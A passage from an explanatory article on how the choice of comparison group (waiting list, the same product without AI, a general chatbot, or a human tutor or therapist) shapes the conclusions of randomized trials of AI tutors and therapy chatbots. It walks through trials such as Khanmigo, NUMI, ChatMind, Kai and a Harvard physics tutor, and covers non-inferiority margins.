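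So and colleagues had planned to detect a difference of d = 0.10 between the two courses. By the rule of thumb from the first section, that takes about 1,600 people per arm, four times as many as they had. The result is still fairly informative about larger effects. The AI arm improved by about 0.15 points less than the other course arm. If the margin of error was about 0.66 points, as in the other two comparisons, the true difference lies between 0.5 points in the AI's favour and 0.8 points against it. So and colleagues take about 3 points as the smallest change that matters clinically, so the AI replies very probably made no important difference to the average person offered the course. However, many people did not complete the later questionnaires, and the analysis assumes that they resembled those who did.

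The AI did slow the drop in participation. About half of each group did the exercise in the first week. By the sixth week, participation had dropped to around 30% without AI and to the low 40s with it. In the statistical model, the odds of taking part fell by 25% a week without AI and by 8% with it.

More participation did not bring more improvement, and a rough calculation shows how little to expect. Suppose that the course without AI really was 0.62 points better than waiting, and that all of this came from the 39.8% who attended at least three sessions. Those people would have gained 0.62 ÷ 0.398 ≈ 1.56 points each. The AI raised the share of people attending at least three sessions by 7.7 percentage points, which would improve the average score by 0.077 × 1.56 ≈ 0.12 points, or d ≈ 0.02. A trial would need some 30,000 people per arm to detect that. Better attendance helps only as much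 as the course does, and this course helped these people little.

The waiting list shows this. An earlier trial of the same course, with 60 people per group, found an advantage of d = 0.65 over a waiting list. Without their own waiting list, So and colleagues would have had to rely on the earlier figure, which is five times the 0.13 they measured. The benefit of a course can vary between people, and half of those in the trial by So and colleagues never did the first exercise.

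The abstract also reports that the AI reduced the share of people with a depression score of 10 or more by 15 percentage points compared with the waiting list (P = 0.046), but this is not good evidence that the AI relieved depression. The result comes from an exploratory analysis of people who had symptoms at the start and, in the two course arms, attended at least three sessions. The analysis kept 38% of the AI arm, 34% of the other course arm and 80% of the waiting list. Because it excluded people who gave up only from the course arms, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. In the same analysis at seven weeks, only the course without AI did better than the waiting list.

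A similar problem affects the finding that people who got a sympathetic message in the first week had ten times the odds of continuing. They could get one only by doing the exercise, and people who do the first exercise are more likely to do the next one anyway.

The AI in this trial used an older kind of language processing, trained on 28,718 records from earlier users of such exercises. A chatbot built on a large language model might hold people's attention better or teach them more, so the result is weak evidence about *a* for a product like Therabot. So and colleagues suspect that this sort of trial is getting harder to run, because developers now build the AI into the whole program. A product that is only an AI chatbot has no version without AI to serve as the comparison.

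### Two AI tutors in one school district

Hamilton County, Tennessee, took part in two trials of AI maths tutors that used different comparison groups. Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, worked on both.

**Khanmigo against usual remedial teaching.** Khan Academy is an online library of lessons and exercises, and Khanmigo is its AI tutor, a chatbot that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested the two together for two school years in 18 middle schools, where pupils who are behind in maths attend a short daily remedial session in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose which grades would spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial teaching.

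Control teachers, who taught as usual, used worksheets, small-group instruction and practice programs such as Waggle, IXL and Zearn. Four of the 18 schools used no software in these sessions, four used only software, and ten combined software with other methods. Attendance was about 94% in both arms, so extra time in the sessions cannot explain the result.

Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year more than pupils in the control grades, and 0.08 in the second year, when they practised more. The gain per term was statistically significant, but the yearly average over both years was only marginally significant. The effect would be larger for pupils who stayed in the sessions all year, about 0.14 in the second year, because many pupils in the main estimate had caught up and left the sessions.

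Practice on Khan Academy could explain the whole gain, without any contribution from the AI tutor, Khanmigo. Other researchers had estimated that pupils using Khan Academy without Khanmigo gain 0.0047 standard deviations per hour on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. In the second year, pupils in the trial practised for about 10.8 hours. At those rates, practice alone would give a gain of between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the measured gain was 0.084.

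That doesn't prove the tutor had no effect. The trial's estimate per hour was 0.0072, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.015, so the tutor could have doubled the benefit of practice or reduced it. The estimates for Khan Academy alone also come from differences between classrooms that were not randomly assigned. Oreopoulos and Low say their design can't isolate the tutor's effect.

The records of what pupils typed are more telling. Almost all of them (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages broke down as follows:

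| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort replies such as "idk" | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

The largest category, bare answers, is hard to interpret because they may be a normal response to a tutor that asks questions. Even on a generous reading, most practice involved no tutoring. Among the pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more. Once the researchers accounted for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more did not improve more. This is only suggestive, because nobody assigned pupils to chat more or less.

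**NUMI with and without its tutor.** *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an additive trial of a different tutor. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils spent one class period on NUMI, a maths practice program built for the experiment, and took a four-question test about a week later.

Everyone got the same videos, practice questions and feedback. Pupils without the AI saw a worked solution when they made a mistake. Pupils with the AI could ask for help with the first step, and after a mistake the tutor took them through the solution with questions along the way. Perhaps because the tutor stepped in without being asked, these pupils used it more than the Khanmigo pupils did. Those of them who had to master each topic averaged 2.3 walkthroughs in the first exercise.

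A second random assignment put half the pupils under the *mastery rule*, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The rest could move on when they liked. Oreopoulos and colleagues expected the AI to help more under the rule, since pupils who can't skip ahead have a reason to understand their mistakes. A third random assignment gave each pupil one of two topics to practise, and the test covered both.

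The AI tutor led pupils to answer about one fewer question in the first exercise and spend 1.6 minutes longer on it. The mastery rule widened the gap in questions answered. Among pupils under the rule who made a mistake, those with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but they took nearly three minutes longer to reach a correct answer.

A week later, under the mastery rule, 40.2% of pupils with the AI correctly answered the test question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. This small difference was marginally significant (P = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, which suggests that the tutor did not simply make pupils better at taking the test. Without the mastery rule, the AI had no clear effect.

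This is one promising result among several outcomes, and Oreopoulos and colleagues call it suggestive. They focus on the first exercise because the AI slowed pupils down so much that many saw less of the second. That is a sensible reason, and they had foreseen the problem, but it leaves out one of the AI's drawbacks. Many pupils reached fewer questions, which matters to a teacher with a 50-minute lesson.

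| | Khanmigo trial | NUMI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison arm | Usual remedial teaching, mostly with other software | The same program without the AI tutor |
| Length | Two school years | One class period |
| Test | The district's standardized maths test | Four questions, about a week later |
| Result | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | About 3 points on one question, under the mastery rule |
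| Supports | Replacing usual remedial sessions with Khan Academy and Khanmigo | Adding a tutor to software that makes pupils keep trying |
| Leaves open | Whether the tutor contributed | Whether NUMI beats ordinary teaching |

The Khanmigo trial is more useful for a district that already pays staff to run remedial sessions. The package costs about $15 per pupil per year and does slightly better than what the schools were doing. A developer deciding whether to build a tutor learns more from the NUMI trial.

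NUMI also had a kind of untreated arm, the topic each pupil did not practise. Pupils with neither the AI nor the mastery rule did 4.3 percentage points better on the first exercise they had practised than on the one they had not. The tutor's 3 points are not far below that gain from practice. But the gain is relative to no practice on the topic, which is a weaker comparison than a normal lesson on it.

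The two results are not comparable, although they are about the same size when standardized. With 37% of pupils answering correctly, a difference of 3.1 percentage points is about 0.06 standard deviations, which matches Khanmigo's yearly gain. But the 3.1-point difference is for a single question after one lesson, while Khanmigo's gain is on a broad test after a year of practice. The tutors and comparison arms also differed.

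A three-arm trial comparing usual teaching, Khan Academy alone, and Khan Academy with Khanmigo would answer both questions, but it would have to be large. If the tutor added 0.03 standard deviations to the gain from practice, the trial would need about 18,000 pupils per arm by the rule of thumb. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce that number considerably, but assigning whole grades to each arm, rather than individual pupils, would raise it again.

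Khanmigo has also changed. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, which had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it. Later that year it redesigned the tutor to start automatically during practice, because pupils had not been asking for help. The trial tested the earlier version, which waited for pupils to ask.

### Scores with the tool and without it

Tutoring trials involve one more choice that can reverse a verdict, which is whether pupils have the tool when they take the test. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured both. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the researchers' business school, nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey took part, in three arms:

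- an open chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT with GPT-4
- a guarded tutor, a similar chatbot that drew on input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers
- no AI, only traditional resources such as the textbook

Pupils practised with whatever their arm provided, then took a test on the same topic without AI. The percentages below come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* and compare each AI arm with the pupils who practised without AI.

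| | Practice problems solved, with the tool | Test score, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Both products look excellent when judged on practice, but on the later test the open chatbot did harm and the tutor made no difference. The pupils and the comparison arm are the same in both columns, and the random assignment is equally sound for both. The results differ because the first column shows what pupils can do with help and the second shows what they have learned.

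A vendor could accurately quote the 127%, but the second column matters more to a school because the aim of practice is for pupils to be able to do the problems afterward. The first column would matter more if pupils were always going to have the tool, as an accountant always has a calculator. Most work falls somewhere in between, and if a trial reports only one column, readers can't weigh the two results for themselves.

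It is unclear why the guarded tutor did not help. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them the answers. NUMI's designers tried to deal with this by having the tutor step in after a mistake and by stopping pupils from skipping ahead. The NUMI trial tested pupils without the AI, so its 3-point result belongs with the second column.

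The open chatbot does not seem to be harmful in every case either. In a November 2026 review from Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe two newer trials in which American college students who studied unfamiliar material with general chatbots did better on tests taken without AI than students who used other resources. In one of them, Contractor and Reyes found that the advantage in knowledge lasted a week. The students may have done better because they used the chatbot to explain things rather than to do the work for them, but the trials also differ from Bastani and colleagues' in the students' age, country and subject, so this explanation is only plausible.

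### A general chatbot as the comparison

The Turkish trial also shows what happens when a general chatbot becomes the comparison arm. If the average test score without AI is set at 100, pupils with the open chatbot scored 83 and pupils with the guarded tutor scored about 100, which is 1.2 times as high (100 ÷ 83 ≈ 1.2). A company could accurately advertise that its tutor teaches 20% better than a general chatbot, although pupils with textbooks did about as well as those with the tutor.

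Whether the 20% figure is misleading depends on how pupils would otherwise practise at home. If they would use ChatGPT, the tutor prevents a real loss, and a school has good reason to offer it. If they would use the textbook, the tutor gives them no benefit.

A general chatbot is a demanding control in some ways. It replies at once, it can talk about anything, and people know it is AI, so the comparison cancels out much of the effect of conversation, novelty and the AI label. The remaining difference comes from the specialised product's prompts, session structure and content, and from the underlying models if the two products use different ones.

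Two trials in Walker and colleagues' review test the design more cleanly than a comparison of two commercial products would. Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German pupils either standard ChatGPT or a GPT-4o chatbot with added prompts about why the subject is useful or how to study it. Neither kind of prompt significantly improved learning. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. One version gave the answer and an explanation immediately, much as a general chatbot would, and the other started with encouragement and hints. Students who got the answer immediately did better afterward, the opposite of what happened in Turkey.

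Walker and colleagues think the content of the added guidance may explain the conflict. The Turkish tutor used guidance from teachers, while the newer tools either got their guidance from the AI itself or added general study advice. There are too few trials to be sure. For now, the fact that a tutor was made for education is a poor reason to assume it beats the free alternative.

### A therapy app against ChatGPT

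Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, put both kinds of comparison into one trial. ChatMind is an app with a generative AI chatbot that follows solution-focused brief therapy, a method in which the therapist asks what a person wants to change and helps them find a small next step. The researchers analysed 147 English-speaking adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, for three weeks:

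- 44 people had access to ChatMind, with instructions to do three sessions a week
- 60 people used ChatGPT three times a week for at least ten minutes, as if it were a therapy chatbot
- 43 people only filled in the questionnaires, with instructions not to use any chatbot for psychological help

The table shows the effects in standard deviations. For depression and anxiety, a negative number means symptoms fell more with the product named first.

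| Outcome | ChatMind vs nothing | ChatGPT vs nothing | ChatMind vs ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.03 |
| Depression and its effect on daily life | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Well-being (more is better) | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

ChatMind reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by 2.67 points more than no intervention. ChatGPT, a free general chatbot, reduced them by 2.47 points more, or about 93% as much. These were the only statistically significant results. ChatMind's effect compared directly with ChatGPT was practically zero. The results table gives it as −0.03, slightly in ChatMind's favour, and the abstract omits the minus sign.

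The trial is far too small to show that the specialised app adds nothing. The 95% interval for the comparison with ChatGPT runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so the app could beat ChatGPT by as much as it beat doing nothing, or lose to it by nearly as much. Kuta and colleagues based their sample size on an effect of d = 1.24, which would be very large for three weeks of chatbot use. With about 50 people per arm, a trial can reliably detect a difference of about 0.55 or more, and two chatbots are unlikely to differ by that much. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 400 people per arm. The researchers describe the small differences in depression and anxiety as trends in the app's favour, but this overstates the evidence, because the well-being score favoured ChatGPT and all the intervals extend well to either side of zero.

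In the ChatMind arm, 39% of people completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT arm. These figures are not quite comparable, because the app tracked its sessions while ChatGPT users only confirmed each week that they had done theirs. ChatMind also needed a promo code, and its structured sessions may have felt repetitive. In the analysis limited to people who completed the study as intended, ChatGPT did slightly better on depression, though not significantly so. Because people chose whether to complete, that analysis doesn't settle whether ChatMind would have done better than ChatGPT if people had used both equally.

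Low use of the app is not a flaw in the data for someone deciding between the two, because an app that people abandon helps them less. An intention-to-treat analysis captures this by including everyone assigned to the app, whether or not they kept using it. The missing data are a more serious weakness. About 40% of participants in each arm did not fill in the final questionnaire, so the analysis has to rely on assumptions about them.

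The comparison arms also differ from ordinary life. Participants in the ChatGPT arm were told to use it three times a week, so the trial may overstate what a general chatbot does for someone who merely has it on their phone. The third arm had agreed to avoid chatbots for psychological help, which limits contamination but means the 0.47 is measured against a way of living that is becoming less common.

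Participants' expectations probably contributed to both of the larger effects. Some participants came through VOS, a wellness app from the same parent company as ChatMind, and participants were generally enthusiastic about AI before they started. Those given either chatbot had more reason to expect to feel better than those who only filled in questionnaires. Expectations were more similar between the two chatbot arms, so comparing them is the better test of the app's therapeutic method, but that comparison would need ten times as many participants.

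Symptom scores also don't measure safety. ChatMind had a detector for talk of suicide or self-harm that directed people to helplines, while the researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards in the other arm. No participant came to harm in either arm, but 104 chatbot users, none of them in treatment for a diagnosed psychiatric condition, are too few to reveal rare events. A health service might reasonably prefer a specialised app with the same average effect if it handled crises better, but a trial like this one can't show whether it does.

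### How many education studies support a causal claim

Most papers on AI in education do not establish what effect an AI tool had, whatever their comparison condition. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 818 papers in the Stanford AI Hub for Education's repository of research relevant to K-12 (kindergarten through high school) and found 20 with strong causal evidence. In their November update, Walker and colleagues raised the total to 52 of 1,686 papers, or about 3%.

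Of the 868 new papers in the update, 201 were randomized trials or *quasi-experiments*, which compare groups that were not formed by chance. After a first screening by a language model, the Stanford researchers read 97 and kept 32. The screening may have discarded some good papers, and most of the collection consists of preprints, so the count is approximate. Schools might most want evidence from American K-12 schools, but only five of the 42 papers on tools for students come from them, and all five are new since the March review.

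Conclusions based on so little evidence can change quickly. In March, Fesler and colleagues wrote, partly on the evidence of Bastani and colleagues' trial, that tools with teaching guardrails showed more promise than general-purpose ones. After the results from Cao and Fütterer, the claim in the November update was only that educational tools do not always outperform general chatbots.

A study can also provide strong causal evidence with a weak comparison. The Stanford screening checks whether a study can attribute a difference to the tool, and any well-run randomized trial can do that, whether its other arm had a textbook, a spreadsheet or another AI. Heldreth and colleagues found that an AI study platform beat a static digital textbook among 58 American high school students, but the trial did not separate the effect of the AI from that of the platform's quizzes, feedback and study guidance.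 Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese students the same GPT-4o tutor in both arms and varied only the order of the practice problems. Choosing the order from each student's behaviour raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations. The second trial isolates the effect of one feature far better, but it can't show whether the students needed a tutor, because both arms had one.

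Summaries can overstate a trial's findings. Walker and colleagues describe NUMI's gain under the mastery rule as significant, but the trial paper gives P = 0.065 for the main comparison and calls the result suggestive. Elsewhere, their review correctly reports that the trial found no significant overall improvement on the delayed test. A school leader who read only the first description would have more confidence in AI tutors than the people who ran the trial did.

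## A human tutor, teacher or therapist as the comparison

Developers like to compare their products with good human tutors and therapists, because a product that did as well would usually cost less. In Dartmouth's announcement of the Therabot trial, for example, the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, called the results comparable to what outpatients get from the best cognitive therapy. But the trial compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, so his claim rests on results from other trials, with different patients and comparison arms. To compare a product with a person directly, researchers need to put both in the same trial.

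### Better, no worse or equal

A trial with a human arm can support the claim that the product is better than the human (superiority), no worse (non-inferiority), or equal (equivalence). Let *D* be the average improvement with the human minus the average improvement with the product, so a positive *D* means the human did better. The 95% confidence interval for *D* is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

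To claim superiority, researchers need the whole interval to lie below zero. For the other two claims they also need a margin, *M*, which is the largest shortfall they would accept in exchange for the product's other advantages, such as its price. Non-inferiority requires the whole interval to lie below *M*, and equivalence requires it to lie between −*M* and *M*. With a margin of 2 points, four possible results would read as follows:

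| 95% interval for *D* | Better than the human? | No worse? | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −1.0 to 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −3.0 to 3.5 | No | No | No |

With an interval from 0.5 to 1.8, the human did significantly better, but the product still counts as no worse because "no worse" here only means "not worse by 2 points or more". Readers need to know the margin to interpret such a claim.

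The interval from −3.0 to 3.5 is typical of a small trial. It includes zero, so researchers would report no significant difference, but the data also fit a therapist who is 3.5 points better. A reader could easily mistake the reported result for evidence that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. If a trial has 20 people per arm, scores have a standard deviation of 5, and both arms improve by exactly the same amount, the interval still extends 1.96 × 5 × √(2/20) ≈ 3.1 points either side of zero. With 200 people per arm, it would extend about 1 point.

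Some trials claim non-inferiority without reporting a confidence interval. Hawke and colleagues describe one in which four weeks of Woebot was judged non-inferior to a clinician-led therapy group. That conclusion came from comparing average depression scores before and after, with no effect size or significance test, so readers can't tell how much worse Woebot might be than the group.

### Choosing the margin

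A wide enough margin lets almost any product pass, so researchers should set it before they see the data and give reasons for it. It should be smaller than a shortfall that patients or pupils would care about, and it must be well below the benefit of the human treatment. If therapy reduces anxiety by 4 points more than waiting does, a product that falls 4 points short of therapy is no better than waiting. A common rule in drug trials is that a new drug may lose at most half of the old drug's proven benefit.

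Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, chose a margin of 1.8 points on the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale from 0 to 21. They tested a program for generalised anxiety from ieso, a British company that also provides therapy by typed messages for the National Health Service (NHS). The program's chatbot leads people through videos, conversations and worksheets that clinicians wrote.

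The 1.8-point margin came from earlier research and is less than half of the 4-point change that counts as a reliable improvement for a single patient. In the study, patients in face-to-face therapy improved by 6.0 points and patients on a waiting list by 1.9, an advantage of 4.1 for therapy. A program that fell short of face-to-face therapy by the full margin would keep roughly 56% of that advantage ((4.1 − 1.8) ÷ 4.1), so the margin is reasonable but not strict.

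A stricter margin is expensive. Palmer and colleagues needed about this many people per group:

n = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ *M*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false claim, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of success if the two treatments are truly equal. With a standard deviation of 5.14 and a margin of 1.8, n is 172. Halving the margin would quadruple n to about 685.

Margins can also add up. If another company tested a new app against ieso's program with the same margin and passed, that app could be as much as 3.6 points worse than face-to-face therapy. It would then lose most of the 4.1-point advantage, even though each product had tested as "no worse" than its comparison.

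### A digital program against NHS therapists

Palmer and colleagues gave all 299 participants the program rather than randomly assigning some to a therapist. They then searched NHS records for patients who resembled the participants in age, starting anxiety and depression, and whether they had a chronic physical illness. One group of these patients had typed therapy from ieso, another had face-to-face therapy in Dorset, mostly some years earlier, and a third was waiting to start treatment.

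| | Everyone offered the treatment | People who did enough of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in anxiety, program | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Fall in anxiety, face-to-face therapy | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Fall in anxiety, typed therapy | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Face-to-face therapy's lead over the program | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | −1.0 (−1.9 to −0.1) |
| Typed therapy's lead over the program | 1.2 (0.4 to 2.0) | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) |

Among everyone offered treatment, the program was non-inferior to face-to-face therapy, because 1.4 is below the margin of 1.8. It was not shown to be non-inferior to typed therapy, because the interval reaches 2.0. Palmer and colleagues say this result approached significance (P = 0.06). But the interval for typed therapy excludes zero, so typed therapy was significantly better than the program.

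The program looks better when the analysis includes only people who did enough of their treatment. Program users had to finish the first three of six modules and the final questionnaires, and only 169 of the 299 did. Researchers often run this kind of analysis in non-inferiority trials, because when many people in both arms give up, intention to treat can make a good treatment and a bad one look alike. Here, typed-therapy patients had to complete their treatment, but the Dorset records didn't show who had, so any Dorset patient who had two to 12 sessions counted. The comparison therefore includes some Dorset patients who quit early, but no program users who did. This probably explains some of the program's 1-point lead over face-to-face therapy.

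Matching also can't balance factors missing from the records. The participants had agreed to try an app and could earn vouchers worth up to £60 for completing modules and assessments. They may have been more motivated than the average NHS patient, or more comfortable with technology.

The program also included human support, so the study compares therapy with an app and a support team, not with an AI working alone. A clinician assessed each participant at the start, and research staff phoned every two weeks. Clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours with each participant, not counting those calls.

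The result also applies only to anxiety. Among everyone offered treatment, depression scores fell by 1.6 points with the program, which was not significantly more than the 1.0 on the waiting list. They fell by 2.7 with face-to-face therapy and 3.3 with typed therapy. This is not surprising, since the program targeted anxiety, but a patient with both problems might see less improvement in depression by choosing it over a therapist.

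### Why a tie needs an untreated arm

A tie between a chatbot and a therapist could mean that both helped or that neither did, as could a tie between a product and its sham.

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A trial can lack it for many reasons, such as a crude questionnaire, patients who are too well to improve much, or therapists who follow their method badly. These flaws usually make the arms look alike, which makes it harder to show that one treatment is better. They also make it easier to conclude that a chatbot is no worse than a therapist, even if the chatbot is useless.

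An untreated arm is the standard remedy. If the therapist beats the untreated arm, the trial was able to detect a benefit, and a tie between chatbot and therapist is good evidence that the chatbot works too. Without that arm, researchers have to assume that therapy helped these patients as much as it helped patients in earlier trials. Palmer and colleagues had a waiting list, and therapy clearly beat it, but they did not assign patients to it at random.

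The untreated arm matters just as much when the product wins, because beating a human treatment is impressive only if the treatment worked.

### Kai against group therapy

Kai is a chatbot from Kai.ai that offers conversation and exercises inside messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, tested it in Israel on 995 distressed university students. They randomly assigned 336 to Kai for 12 weeks, 331 to weekly group therapy with a psychologist, and 328 to a waiting list.

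Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell by 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy (95% interval 1.67 to 2.67). The researchers' university, Reichman University, announced in its press release *Therapy at your fingertips* that Kai "even outperformed human-led group therapy" in reducing anxiety.

That is true, but Kai's advantage over the waiting list was 2.15 points, so group therapy did about as well as waiting and was no harder to beat. The university left this out of its press release. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026), a report on the psychology news site PsyPost, included it.

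The average scores are in a companion paper, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026). It covers 977 students and has the same registration number as the main paper, so the students in the two papers are probably almost all the same people.

| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
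| Anxiety after 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| Depression at the start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| Depression after 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |

Anxiety rose by about 1.2 points in both comparison arms and fell by 0.9 with Kai, so more than half of Kai's advantage comes from students in the comparison arms getting worse. The advantage is still real, since all three arms lived through the same months, which Shoshani describes as a time of prolonged national stress. But Kai's main effect may have been to keep students from getting worse.

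Without the waiting list, readers might have assumed that the group therapy reduced anxiety as much as it usually does, and concluded that Kai's total benefit was 2.17 points plus that amount. Compared with the waiting list, Kai's total benefit was about 2.15 points, or around 0.4 standard deviations.

The trial probably didn't miss a large benefit from group therapy. If the comparison between group therapy and the waiting list had the same margin of error as the others, about 0.5 points, group therapy reduced anxiety by at most half a point more than waiting. The trial could detect a benefit on this scale, since it detected Kai's. This form of group therapy therefore probably did little for these students' anxiety.

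Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 group sessions, so attendance was not the problem. At 90 minutes each, that is about 15 hours, close to the 16 hours Kai's users spent with it if their weekly average of 82 minutes held for all 12 weeks. But each group had about 20 students, so an equal share of a session was four and a half minutes per person, while Kai replied to each student individually and at any hour. In *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, an interview on the medical news site HCPLive, Shoshani suggested that a weekly group may not have been enough at such a stressful time, and said she would not call AI better than therapy.

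Depression gives a more useful comparison because group therapy did work for it. In the companion paper, depression scores improved by 1.25 points more with group therapy than on the waiting list (95% interval 0.61 to 1.90), and by 1.91 points more with Kai. Kai's lead over group therapy was 0.65 points (95% interval 0.01 to 1.30), which was not significant under the stricter threshold of P < 0.01 that the researchers used because they had five outcomes.

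HCPLive's headline called the overall result a match. For depression, the best-supported claim is "no worse". A 99% interval, which fits the stricter threshold, runs from about 1.5 points in Kai's favour to 0.2 points against it, and no sensible margin on a 27-point scale would be smaller than 0.2. The trial's protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), predicted "equal or superior results to traditional therapy" but set no margin. This omission matters little here, but it would have mattered a lot if the result had been closer.

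The evidence is weaker three months later. Only 64% of the students answered the final questionnaires, and group therapy's advantage over the waiting list in reducing depression was no longer statistically significant.

Shoshani, the lead author, is a professor at Reichman University and also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, and so has a stake in the result. As precautions, an assistant with no ties to the company carried out the random assignment, and the data analysts did not know which arm was which. But these precautions don't affect the choice of comparison, and a group of 20 is probably easier to outperform than individual therapy. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), dates from about a month after data collection began. It also lists substance use as a primary outcome, while the main paper's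 abstract does not.

### An AI tutor against a Harvard class

In the autumn of 2023, Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and his colleagues compared an AI tutor with his own active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. One group of students took the first week's lesson at home with the tutor while the other took it in class, and the next week they swapped. With this crossover design, researchers can compare students with themselves, so differences in ability matter less.

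The class was a strong comparison because physics education researchers have spent decades testing active learning. Even so, Kestin and colleagues reported that students' median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class.

The size of that advantage depends on how the gains are calculated. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), a re-analysis of the public data with the same title as the trial paper, shows how the trial team got its figure. The median score after the lesson was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. The team subtracted the median of all the pre-test scores, 2.75, from both, which gave gains of 1.75 and 0.75. Subtracting each student's own pre-test score instead gives median gains of 1.58 and 1.21, so the tutor's gain is only 31% larger.

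The re-analysis also includes a model that adjusts for pre-test scores, which estimates the tutor's advantage at 0.69 points, or a final score about 19% higher (95% interval 12% to 26%). This percentage is not comparable with "more than double", because a final score includes what the student already knew. The same model predicts that a student who began at 2.75 would gain about 0.85 points in class and 1.53 with the tutor, or 1.8 times as much. The sceptical and enthusiastic readings therefore differ less than the percentages suggest, and the advantage is easier to interpret in points.

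Missing data are a bigger problem, because only 122 of the 194 students have scores for both lessons. Judging by the counts, 52 have scores only for the class and 20 only for the tutor. If the students who skipped the lesson at home were less motivated, the tutor's average comes from a more motivated group than the class's. Among students who did both lessons, the tutor's advantage falls slightly to 0.61 points.

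There is also some doubt about how well the team matched the content, the time and the test. Potkalitsky points out in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* that Kestin's team built the tutor around the unit's exact objectives, problems and feedback. It had the correct solutions in advance and gave help one step at a time, which a general chatbot would not do. Students spent less time with the tutor than in class, so extra practice can't explain its advantage. But they worked alone at home, and good step-by-step solutions might have helped them about as much. The researchers also wrote the tests around the same material. Potkalitsky cites a review of older tutoring software that found much smaller effects on standardized tests than on tests close to what the software taught.

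The trial had no untaught control group, but this matters less for physics than for anxiety, because people seldom learn a physics topic in a week without being taught. Scores rose after the class, which is reasonable evidence that the class worked and that the AI tutor beat something useful. The result supports a carefully built AI tutor for able students on a short unit, but the trial compared it with a class, not a human tutor.

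### Supervised AI, human tutors and written hints

Eedi, a British maths platform, offers pupils one-to-one chats with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) compared these tutors with LearnLM, a Google model with further training for teaching. The trial covered 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to get either a written hint or a chat after a wrong answer to the first question of a unit. For each chat, the platform randomly chose a human tutor or LearnLM to lead it. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it.

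| Share of pupils who | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at once | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Got any of the questions after the help right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The hints serve as the untreated arm, although they are themselves a kind of help. Students corrected a mistake immediately 26 percentage points more often with human tutors than with hints, so the trial could clearly distinguish strong help from weak. LearnLM's near-tie with the tutors is therefore informative.

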